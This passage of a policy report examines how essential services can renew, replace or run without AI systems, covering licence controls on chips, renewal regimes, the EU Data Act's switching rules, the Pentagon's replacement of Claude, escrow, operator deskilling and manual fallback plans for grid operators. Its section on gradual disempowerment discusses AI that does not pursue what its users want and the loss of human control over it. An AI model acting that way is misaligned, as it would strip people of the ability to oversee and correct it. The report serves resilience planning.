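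Both papers present designs rather than chips in production. The closest working products serve commercial purposes. Intel has sold server processors with extra features that a paid licence switches on. Nvidia's software for sharing a chip among virtual computers borrows a time-limited licence and renews it automatically. If renewal fails, performance falls in stages. Neither product has to withstand a government determined to evade it. Ansari's taxonomy covers controls on running models rather than on chips. Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 controls have a commercial basis today, but rates none adequate against a state with advanced capabilities.

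Chip licences are poorly suited to critical infrastructure. They were meant to control exports and dangerous training, and a chip cannot detect whether it is running a power grid or a chatbot. Petrie's first design also relies on firmware that cannot be returned to an older version, so engineers could not roll back a faulty update.

### How often anyone refuses

Nobody has run a renewal scheme for critical AI long enough to measure the results. The nearest evidence comes from sunset laws, which close a government agency on a set date unless legislators renew it, and from drugs that regulators approve before the evidence is complete.

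Most agencies survive a sunset review. Texas passed its sunset law in 1977 and has since abolished more than 80 agencies, but it transferred the work of about half of them to other bodies. An agency that loses its renewal gets about a year to wind down. Kearney reported in *Sunset* (1990) that 36 American states had passed sunset laws and that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much time and money.

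A renewal date also gives leverage to people with other aims. In 2017, a political dispute over unrelated bills held up the renewal of the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, and the governor had to call a special session of the legislature to keep the board open. A grid operator's permission could become a bargaining chip in the same way if politicians rather than technical staff had to renew it.

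Drug approvals allow a rough comparison between the two defaults. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, while it runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The approval does not expire. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, 29 (63%) had become regular approvals, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 22%, and 15% were still undecided. Only 20 of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit in the confirming trials, so at least nine gained regular approval without showing one.

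Evidence often arrives late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 35 of 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished trials had passed a planned completion date. Removing a drug can be slow even after its trial fails. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019 and stayed on the market until 2023.

The EU's conditional drug approvals expire after one year, and the company has to apply for renewal each time. According to the European Medicines Agency's review of the first ten years, regulators granted 30 between 2006 and 2016 and revoked or suspended none. Two ended for commercial reasons. In September 2023, the agency's experts advised against renewing the approval of Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, but the Commission did not end it until March 2025. The drug remained authorised in the meantime because an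 application for renewal keeps the old approval valid until the Commission decides.

The two groups of drugs differ, so these figures can't show which default works better, but they suggest that an annual expiry date does little by itself to make regulators refuse renewal. In the exposure formula, d therefore has to be the probability that reviewers find a fault and act on it. If they find half of all faults but act on only half of those, d is 0.25, and a one-year term leads to 3.5 years of exposure instead of the 1.5 years it would be if they acted on every fault they found.

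European regulators are ending routine renewals for ordinary medicines. Approvals will be valid indefinitely by default under a reform that enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). The European Medicines Agency says this avoids "unnecessary administrative burden linked to renewals", though its scientific committees can still require a renewal on safety grounds.

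The Commission has also proposed that medical device certificates, which now last at most five years, should generally have no end date, according to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*. Notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, says certificates would stay valid unless someone makes a reasoned decision to limit, suspend or withdraw them.

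The argument against routine renewal applies well to a medicine that has been sold with the same ingredients for 20 years, but less well to an AI system whose model, prompts and surroundings change every few months. A reasonable compromise would be to start with one-year terms, lengthen them as the system builds a track record, and return to one year after a major change.

### When the service cannot do without the system

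Reviewers may find a fault and still renew permission, because refusing would interrupt the service. In November 2014, the inspector general of the US Office of Personnel Management reported that 11 of the agency's major computer systems were running without a valid authorisation, and recommended that the director consider shutting such systems down. The agency kept them running, partly because it needed them to do its work. In April 2015, its chief information officer extended every authorisation that had expired or would expire by September 2016.

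In the same months, the agency discovered that hackers had stolen records on about 22 million people. Timely reviews might not have prevented the theft, but the episode shows that an end date achieves little if nobody is willing to stop the system. The extension also removed the pressure to finish the reviews.

A regulator can face the same problem with an entire industry. The EU's stricter rules for medical devices required manufacturers to get new certificates, but the notified bodies that issue them could not keep up. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* reports that the EU therefore extended the transition periods several times. According to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*, the extensions were also meant to prevent product shortages. Without them, patients would have lost access to devices because of a backlog rather than a fault. If the Commission requires certificates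 for AI in critical infrastructure, it could create the same backlog, particularly if all the systems come up for renewal at once, so staggered renewal dates would help.

Refusing renewal is easier if the deployer has a working fallback, so a regulator could require a recent test of the fallback before every renewal. Reviewers also need options between full renewal and a complete stop. They could renew the balancing AI's permission to propose targets but not to send them, or grant a 90-day extension while the company repairs a fault. To prevent a repeat of the personnel agency's blanket extension, the rules could limit each system to two such extensions and require the regulator to publish the reason for each.

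## The right to export a model and change supplier

A company may need to replace its AI system if a regulator refuses to renew a permission, or if the supplier goes bankrupt, doubles its price or falls out with a government. An export right is a legal or contractual right to take the model, data and configuration to another supplier. Its value depends on what the supplier hands over, and companies that sell access to their own models over the internet nearly always keep the weights.

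### What a deployer needs in order to leave

A grid company would need eight things to rebuild its balancing AI with another supplier. Hosted services differ, but most follow roughly this pattern:

| Part | Does a hosted service usually release it? | If the company cannot get it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | No, unless the model is open-weight | It has to use a different model |
| Fine-tuned additions | Rarely for closed models, often for open-weight ones | It can train new ones from the same examples |
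| Training data | Yes, if the company supplied it | It has to collect examples again |
| Prompts | Yes, except the supplier's own hidden instructions | It has to write and test new ones |
| Retrieval index | Sometimes | It can rebuild the index from the original documents |
| Logs | In part, and often for a limited time | It loses the record of what the AI did |
| Test sets | Yes | It cannot tell whether a replacement is good enough |
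| Agent memory | Depends on who runs the agent software | The new agent starts with no record of recent work |

The company can get most of this without a legal right to it by keeping its own copies from the first day. If it uses a model gateway, the gateway can store every request and reply on the company's own computers.

Fine-tuned additions are a special case because they don't work alone. Many companies fine-tune with a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. One layer of a model is a grid of numbers, W. The addition is the product of two much thinner grids, B and A, and the adapted layer is:

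W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, together they hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. B and A record only changes to W, so they are no help with a different model. That model's matrices may differ in size, which makes it impossible to add the changes. Even if the sizes match, the numbers in each position have a different function, so the addition changes the wrong things.

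A company therefore gains from exporting an addition only if its new supplier runs the same base model. The training examples are more portable because the company can use them to train an addition for a different model. If the old model wrote some of those examples, the company should check its contract first. OpenAI's terms, for instance, forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. A grid forecasting tool probably doesn't compete with OpenAI, but written permission would remove any doubt.

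### The EU's switching rules

The EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to switch since 12 September 2025. It applies to services that offer on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, a definition that Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 Questions About the EU Data Act* calls "undeniably broad". A hosted model seems to fit it. But BCLP, another law firm, says software services are covered only if the computing resources they offer are scalable, elastic and configurable. A supplier of a finished forecasting product might argue that it sells forecasts rather than computing resources.

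According to Mishcon de Reya, whether the rules apply depends on the customer's location. An American supplier has to follow them when it serves a utility in France, but a utility in Britain has no rights under them.

A switch has three periods, which Taylor Wessing sets out:

| Period | Length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At most two months | The customer announces that it is leaving, even in the middle of a contract |
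| Transition | At most 30 days, unless either side needs longer | The customer moves its data while the old service continues |
| Retrieval | At least 30 days | The customer can still collect data from the old supplier |

If a supplier cannot finish the transition in 30 days for technical reasons, it must explain why and may take up to seven months. During the switch, it must give reasonable assistance, keep the service running with due care and warn of known risks to continuity, according to a guide on Mondaq.

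The standard periods add up to about four months. Afterwards the supplier has to erase the customer's data, which protects confidentiality but also removes the option of switching back. One of the Claude Code faults described earlier lasted 34 days. A company that found a fault like that in its new system after the erasure might be unable to return to the old one, so negotiating a longer retrieval period would be sensible.

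Customers are entitled to their "exportable data", which means the inputs, outputs and metadata that their use of the service generates, directly or indirectly, excluding the supplier's intellectual property and trade secrets. They can also take "digital assets", such as applications, though Lindahl's *New requirements for cloud portability in the EU Data Act* notes that customers must have the right to use these assets. Under the act, that right must be independent of the contract they are leaving.

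The act does not mention model weights. It almost certainly does not cover a supplier's base weights, because they are the supplier's property and the customer's permission to use them ends with the contract. An open-weight model that the customer uploaded would normally count as a digital asset, because the licence continues after the customer leaves the supplier.

Fine-tuned additions are harder to classify. The customer could argue that its own data and use of the service generated them. The supplier could reply that exporting them would reveal something about its secret base model. Lawyers' summaries support either side, depending on what they emphasise. Faegre Drinker describes exportable data as a broad category but also stresses the protection of trade secrets. Suppliers must list in the contract what they exclude as trade secrets, so a deployer can settle the matter before signing.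 A customer that won this argument would still get only the addition, without the base model it depends on.

The rules are weaker for some of the systems that are hardest to replace. Services that a supplier builds for one customer and does not sell widely are exempt from some duties, although Fondia says their suppliers must still export data in a machine-readable format. An AI system built to balance one region's grid could fall into this group. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lifting most of the switching duties for customised services under contracts signed by 12 September 2025.

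The rules also don't guarantee that the new service will work as well. Suppliers of basic computing power have to help customers reach equivalent results elsewhere, while suppliers of other services have to provide open interfaces and compatibility with common standards (Alston & Bird, 2025). A company moving from one hosted model to another would have to handle any change in performance itself.

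### How often customers switch

Suppliers may charge customers the cost of switching until 12 January 2027, after which they may not charge for switching. According to A-Team Insight, they can still charge penalties for ending a contract early, which are separate from switching charges.

The end of charges for moving data out of a cloud will probably make little difference to a utility. Moving 20 terabytes of logs and documents out of Amazon's cloud costs around $1,800 at its usual list price for small volumes, about 9 cents a gigabyte, which is much less than an engineer's monthly salary. The largest cloud companies have waived these fees since 2024 for customers who leave completely.

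Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change supplier in a year. It concluded that technical and commercial barriers were holding customers back, although some of those who stay are presumably satisfied with their supplier.

Evidence about AI suppliers in particular is weaker. Bain & Company cite a 2026 Zapier survey of more than 500 American executives, in which 74% said losing their main AI supplier would disrupt operations. Of those who had tried to switch, 58% said the attempt failed or took far more effort than they expected. Zapier sells software for connecting applications, so it has an interest in the subject. The 58% also combines failed moves with difficult ones, which are very different outcomes for a hospital.

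### Exit plans for financial firms

The Data Act mainly regulates suppliers, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also places duties on customers. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that depends on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function must have a plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting its business. The firm must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically.

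Under DORA, a firm's exit plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. The contract must also include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service. A bank that uses a hosted model to block fraudulent payments would probably need such a plan. Since DORA gives the bank no right to the model's weights, the plan would have to rely on a different model or a simpler program.

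This is closer to a reversibility requirement than anything that applies to power companies. NIS2 requires them to manage supplier risks and plan for continuity, but not to prepare an exit. The US government's purchasing guidance of April 2025 tells civilian agencies to protect themselves against lock-in, including through terms on data and model portability. The guidance exempts national security systems, where the government's most difficult replacement took place a year later.

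### The Defense Department's replacement of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. For a time it was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

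On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave departments like Defense six months to phase them out. A memorandum of 5 March required their removal from the Defense Department's systems within 180 days, by 1 September. These dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

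A source close to Palantir, the software company that hosted Claude for the military, told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". The tools people had built around the model were harder to replace. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its system for intelligence analysis and targeting, because it contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. Developers expected to lose agents they had made for searching large datasets, and some staff went back to doing such searches by hand in Excel. The head of one security contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

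Some staff who were still building workflows with Claude also deliberately put off replacing it, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly in case the government and Anthropic reached an agreement. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to a new supplier and keeping a quick way back to the old one.

The courts did little to reduce this uncertainty. The California court set aside one of the two legal designations against Anthropic on 27 August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November.

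In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, after the deadline had passed, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By 5 October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC story carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The replacement took about seven months and finished at most five weeks late.

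That is much faster than the contractor's estimate for certification, but the department had several advantages. It could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacement. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch, and OpenAI agreed to supply its models within hours of the blacklisting. Claude also had a fairly limited role, summarising information for staff with no direct connection to weapons. A balancing AI that sends commands to power stations would be harder to replace.

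It is less clear how well the new systems work. Michael said that Maven's users liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he gave no measurements and had led the negotiations against Anthropic. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, warned in Scientific American that users would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Michael conceded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model.

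Several civilian agencies stopped much more abruptly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which would have been more useful to do before the order.

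### Escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party, the escrow agent, holds a copy of the supplier's product and releases it to the customer if the supplier fails. Companies have long used escrow for source code, the human-readable form of a program. The supplier deposits the code and updates it periodically. The contract lists the events that trigger a release, usually bankruptcy or an end to support. When the customer reports such an event, the supplier typically has a week or two to object. The agent then releases the code unless the supplier has objected, in which case it waits for a ruling.

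The deposit for an AI model would have to include the weights, the serving software, the settings, any fine-tuned additions and a licence that allows the customer to run the model once the deposit is released. Suppliers would have to update the deposit with every new version. Someone should load the deposited copy and run the customer's test set on it, since a missing file could make the rest useless.

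Copying a large model is easier than getting the hardware to run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Running it requires at least eight high-end chips with about 140 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. A customer without that equipment could wait weeks for it before being able to use the model.

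Escrow seems realistic for a small company that sells a specialised forecasting model and might go bankrupt. The largest developers have much less reason to agree to it, because the weights are among their most valuable assets. Escrow would also not have helped the Pentagon, whose supplier was solvent and willing to continue.

### Open weights and preserved models

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has less need to change supplier. Its copy is unaffected by price rises and keeps working if the developer retires the model or goes bankrupt. However, the company's right to use the model depends on the licence. The licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss models permits commercial use indefinitely, but Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not give companies based in the EU the right to use the models.

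The company also takes over work that a hosted supplier would do, such as maintaining spare hardware, repairing the serving software and watching for new attacks. It usually gives up some performance too, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their strongest models only as hosted services. As a fallback, though, a smaller open-weight model that can produce cautious targets on one or two chips may be more useful to a control room than a stronger model it could lose access to.

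Preservation commitments offer customers much less than a right to export would. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its released models could let the company study how an old model behaved in a past incident, but it gives customers no right to use that model. The promise is also assured only while the company exists, and customers of a bankrupt supplier would need the model after that.

### Export makes recall harder

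An exported copy protects the deployer because the supplier cannot switch it off, but this is also dangerous if the model turns out to have a serious flaw. Suppose the supplier discovers that its model will help almost anyone attack a water system if they phrase the request in a certain way. It can withdraw the hosted version within minutes, but it can only ask the holders of exported copies to delete them, and it has no reliable way to check that they did.

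More copies also make theft more likely. If each holder has a 1% chance per year of having its copy stolen, and these chances are independent, three holders have a 3% chance of at least one theft and 100 holders have a 63% chance. Recall also gets harder, because a thief or a careless owner can spread the model again from a single remaining copy. If each holder is 95% likely to delete its copy on request, again independently, all three will do so 86% of the time, but all 100 will do so less than 1% of the time.

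Ansari points out that controls enforced by a hosting company stop working when people run models locally. A grid company that exports a model can still block commands from its own copy at the power stations, but the developer becomes less able to stop other people from misusing the model elsewhere. The grid company would benefit from an export right, while people outside it would bear much of the risk of misuse.

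The Pentagon already had something close to an exported copy. The court in California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic also could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could enforce its limits on use only through the contract. The Pentagon had initially justified the ban partly by the risk that Anthropic would disable the model during an operation.

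The appeals court nevertheless accepted that there was a risk, citing the possibility of models "shutting down unexpectedly", according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department could not rely on systems that stay "trapped in amber", in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This reasoning did not depend on a hidden switch. Whatever the merits of the ban, it shows a limit of export: a copy secures the version a deployer has today but gives the deployer no claim on the next one, which may contain repairs it needs.

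Several compromises keep the weights in fewer hands:

| Arrangement | If the supplier goes bankrupt | If a government withdraws the model | Can the developer still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer holds the weights | Service continues | The copy still works, but using it may be illegal | No |
| Escrow | Service resumes after release and installation | The agent would probably have to refuse release | Yes, until release |
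| Second approved operator | Service continues if the contract allows it | Both operators have to stop | Yes, through the operators |
| Export of everything except the weights | Deployer moves to another model | Deployer moves to another model | Yes |

Switching to a second operator is the quickest remedy for an outage at one host or a dispute with it. Amazon and Google already sell access to Claude alongside Anthropic, but all three depend on the same developer, and the June 2026 order removed two Claude models for every customer. A contract could let the second operator keep running the model for a year after a bankruptcy or a price dispute but require it to stop after a serious safety finding. An independent party would have to decide which had happened, because a developer could describe a commercial decision as a safety one.

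For most critical infrastructure, exporting everything except the weights seems the best way to prepare for a change of supplier. The developer can still recall a dangerous model, and the export remains useful after a faulty update or a safety recall. But the deployer can switch quickly only if it has already adapted its prompts to a second model and tested them, which means paying for two systems while using only one. A utility that fears losing every foreign supplier at once has a stronger reason to hold model weights itself. An open-weight model would meet that need without adding much to the risk of theft, because anyone can already download it.

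## Running essential services without the AI

Even a well-prepared change of supplier takes days or weeks, and a cyberattack or a government order could make several models unavailable at once. Until a model is available again, a grid company has to run its service without AI. It can usually do this when it first installs an AI system, because the old staff and tools are still there, but it tends to lose the ability later without anyone deciding to give it up.

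### How dependence grows

Suppose that 40 operators at a utility's control centre deal with faults and with requests to switch off power lines for repair. The utility installs an AI system that lets 10 operators do the same work. Over the next five years, four things happen:

- Thirty operators retire or change jobs, and the utility does not replace them.
- The utility stops paying for the old planning software, which nobody opens any more.
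- It connects thousands of home batteries and solar panels, which the AI can coordinate but 40 people could not.
- Repair crews and neighbouring grid companies begin to plan their own work around the AI's forecasts.

Reversing the steps might take a month after the first and several years after the fourth, because the reversals depend on one another. Each step looks reversible at the time, since the utility can hire operators, buy software, limit new connections and warn its neighbours. But new operators need the old software to train on and experienced colleagues to teach them, and even a full team of 40 could not meet the new demand. Nothing goes wrong in the meantime, so the accounts show a saving every year but not the utility's lost ability to run without the AI.

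Sometimes people are the only fallback from the start. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Conventional automatic control could not manage the column, so operators had been using their own judgement to adjust its valves by hand. The plant later adopted the AI permanently, so its operators have fewer chances to use that judgement.

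Managers may not know how much their utility depends on AI. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for systems that staff use without approval or records, for example to diagnose faults or write code. A utility that lists only its approved AI will underestimate what it would lose in an outage.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument from single organisations to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, they have less reason to do so, and direct controls such as voting and consumer choice also weaken. Changes in one area can reinforce changes in another. For instance, a culture that admires AI decisions makes it easier for a government to hand more decisions to AI. The paper calls the result gradual disempowerment and argues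 that it could become permanent without any sudden jump in what AI can do.

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the convincing versions of this story require either that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it does not pursue what its users want, or that power ends up with a small group of people instead of leaving human hands. If AI does what its owners want, the owners keep the income from their property, and leaders can ask a truthful AI whether they are about to lose control. Davidson doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would then let themselves be pushed aside. A slow process also gives people time to notice the problem and respond with AI's help. If the AI is well aligned, handing decisions to it could be an improvement.

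*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) argues against a similar hope, that giving every person a loyal AI assistant would be enough. Companies and states would have assistants too, and could pay for stronger ones. Someone who sues a large company today may outwit its human lawyers, but a cheap assistant would probably lose to the company's best model. The company's AI systems could also coordinate easily, while those of millions of individuals would pursue different goals. Kulveit concludes that people also need institutions, especially a state, designed to preserve their influence.

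Neither side has much evidence, and the dispute about humanity as a whole may stay unresolved for a long time. For a power grid, Davidson's claim that people can respond once they see the problem matters most. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to AI is not disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights and ways to replace the system. Jedlička (2026) adds in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that speeds the process up and leave out public resistance, which could reverse it. That criticism seems fair, but protests after a blackout could force a utility to switch off its AI within days, while training the operators to replace it would take much longer.

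### Do people lose the skill?

Keeping staff helps only if they can still do the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop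 remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the doctors may have been more rushed. The study has no data on how long they spent looking, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap.

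Two other results in the study make skill loss look less certain. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Either the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, also hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

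A Norwegian trial took the AI away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases. They counted the share of patients with at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
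| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group showed a significant change between the first and last phases. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

The two studies may also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish design is closer to the situation in a control room, where operators must perform well in the first hour of an outage and could not wait for their skills to recover.

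Other evidence from medicine is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although doctors may improve over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, found that training with AI was associated with better examinations later, but it studied only six doctors.

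Airlines have long relied on automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft and read the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. The study had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation.

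In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The researchers compared existing groups, which may have differed in other ways.

If control rooms are similar, operators will still know how to open a switch but may struggle to work out which one to open next. Even experienced operators should therefore practice diagnosis and planning without the AI's forecasts.

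### Ukraine's grid and London's blood tests

Two well-documented failures show how services cope when they lose ordinary automation. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and used them to open substation circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the training organisation SANS and the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The attackers also wiped computers and disabled the devices that carried remote commands to the substations.

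Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. More than two months later, breakers at 16 substations still did not respond to remote commands, so staff had to keep operating them by hand, as Kim Zetter reported in *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (2016).

In June 2024, criminals attacked the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. Staff went back to paper, but they could not keep up. The two most affected hospital groups postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures over the following months, according to NHS England. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in a patient's death.

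The fallback also drew on a reserve that other hospitals needed. Staff could not match blood to patients at the usual speed, so they relied more on type O, which most patients can receive. This helped run down national stocks, and in July the blood service asked hospitals across England to restrict their use of type O.

The outcomes probably differed because of the amount of manual work involved. A crew could restore a Ukrainian substation by closing a few breakers, which the companies had kept operable by hand. The London laboratories handled far more tests than staff could process on paper. A service that has grown too large to run without its AI would have the same problem as the laboratories.

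Neither organisation lost an AI system, so the cases cannot show how well people would replace one. Closing a breaker is also much simpler than balancing a grid. Both cases attracted attention because they went badly, so they provide little evidence of how often a fallback works.

### What a fallback plan has to specify

The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies on AI in industrial control warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It advises them to design the AI so that it can fail without disrupting critical operations and to include AI failures in their incident plans. It sets no staff numbers or time limits, so each company has to choose its own. For the AI that balances the grid, a plan might look like this:

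| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Minimum service | Hospitals, water pumps and telephone exchanges keep their supply; other customers may lose power for up to two hours a day |
| Staff | Two operators on duty at all times |
| Retained equipment | The old scheduling program, separate sensor readings, and telephone lines to the power stations |
| Practice | 90 hours a year for each operator |
| Handover | Operators send their first targets within 20 minutes |
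| Duration | The plan works for three months |

The minimum service comes first because everything else depends on it. A grid company cannot balance only part of a grid, but it can make balancing easier by running extra power stations as a safety margin or by disconnecting some customers in turn.

Keeping two operators on duty around the clock requires a staff of about ten. A week has 168 hours, and one person covers perhaps 35 of them after leave and training, so each post needs about five people. A plan that provides only two operators will fail after a day or two because they will need to sleep.

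The equipment has to work without the AI, its supplier and, preferably, the network that connects them. It also has to keep up with changes to the grid, because a scheduling program that omits the newest batteries and power lines will give wrong results.

No study has established how much practice control-room operators need. Ninety hours a year is roughly one shift a month. Under aviation's recent-experience rules, US airline pilots must make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days. Since 2013 the US aviation regulator has also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in normal service when conditions are suitable. Control-room operators could similarly balance the grid themselves on quiet nights, with the AI running alongside as a check.

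The handover has to take less time than the service can run safely without new decisions. If power stations can safely follow a cautious schedule for 30 minutes after the AI stops, a 20-minute handover leaves 10 minutes to spare. NERC's standard for the loss of a grid control centre allows up to two hours to bring the backup fully into operation, which would be far too long here unless something else balanced the grid in the meantime. Only regular drills can show whether staff can complete the handover in 20 minutes.

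Under the fallback requirement that Montana dropped from its bill, companies would have needed a plan of this general kind. Without such a requirement, they will decide whether to have one mainly based on cost.

### What a reserve costs

The control centre where AI lets 10 operators do the work of 40 is a useful example, because staff there can handle some repair requests and postpone others. If the AI fails, the share of the work they can still do is:

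share = (people available × their speed) / operators needed without AI

If the 10 operators are as fast as the old team, the share is 10/40, or 25%. If they work at 80% of that speed because they are out of practice, the share is 20%. Without the old software, it could be close to zero.

Suppose an operator costs $120,000 a year. The AI then saves $3.6 million a year in wages, before the cost of the AI. The utility could spend part of this on a reserve. Retained software and equipment cost $300,000 a year. Everyone except the full-time reservists needs 90 hours of practice a year, about 5% of their working time, at a cost of $6,000 per person. Part-time reservists have other jobs at the utility and join the control room only in an emergency. Suppose also, for simplicity, that everyone works at 80% of the old speed.

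| Who can take over | Share of work | Yearly cost | Share of wage saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 operators | 20% | $0.36 million | 10% |
| The 10 operators and 20 part-time reservists | 60% | $0.48 million | 13% |
| The 10 operators and 20 full-time reservists | 60% | $2.76 million | 77% |
| The 10 operators and 40 full-time reservists | 100% | $5.16 million | 143% |

These figures are invented, but the differences between the rows would probably remain with more realistic ones. A full-time reserve large enough to do all the work costs more than the AI saves, so no company would choose it. A part-time reserve is much cheaper because its members do useful work the rest of the year. Adding 20 members costs $120,000 a year. If the utility loses its AI once every ten years, they are worth having as long as their extra work during that outage is worth more than $1.2 million.

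Calling up the part-time reserve during an outage stops the reservists' usual work, which may be acceptable for a week but not for three months. Reservists may also be hard to find, since former operators are the best candidates and there are fewer of them every year. As demand grows, the reserve can handle a smaller share of the work. If the control centre's work grows by half, it would take 60 operators to do it without AI, and the same 30 people could handle only 40% of it. A utility could recalculate this share before it connects more batteries, and add reservists or slow the connections if the share falls below its minimum.

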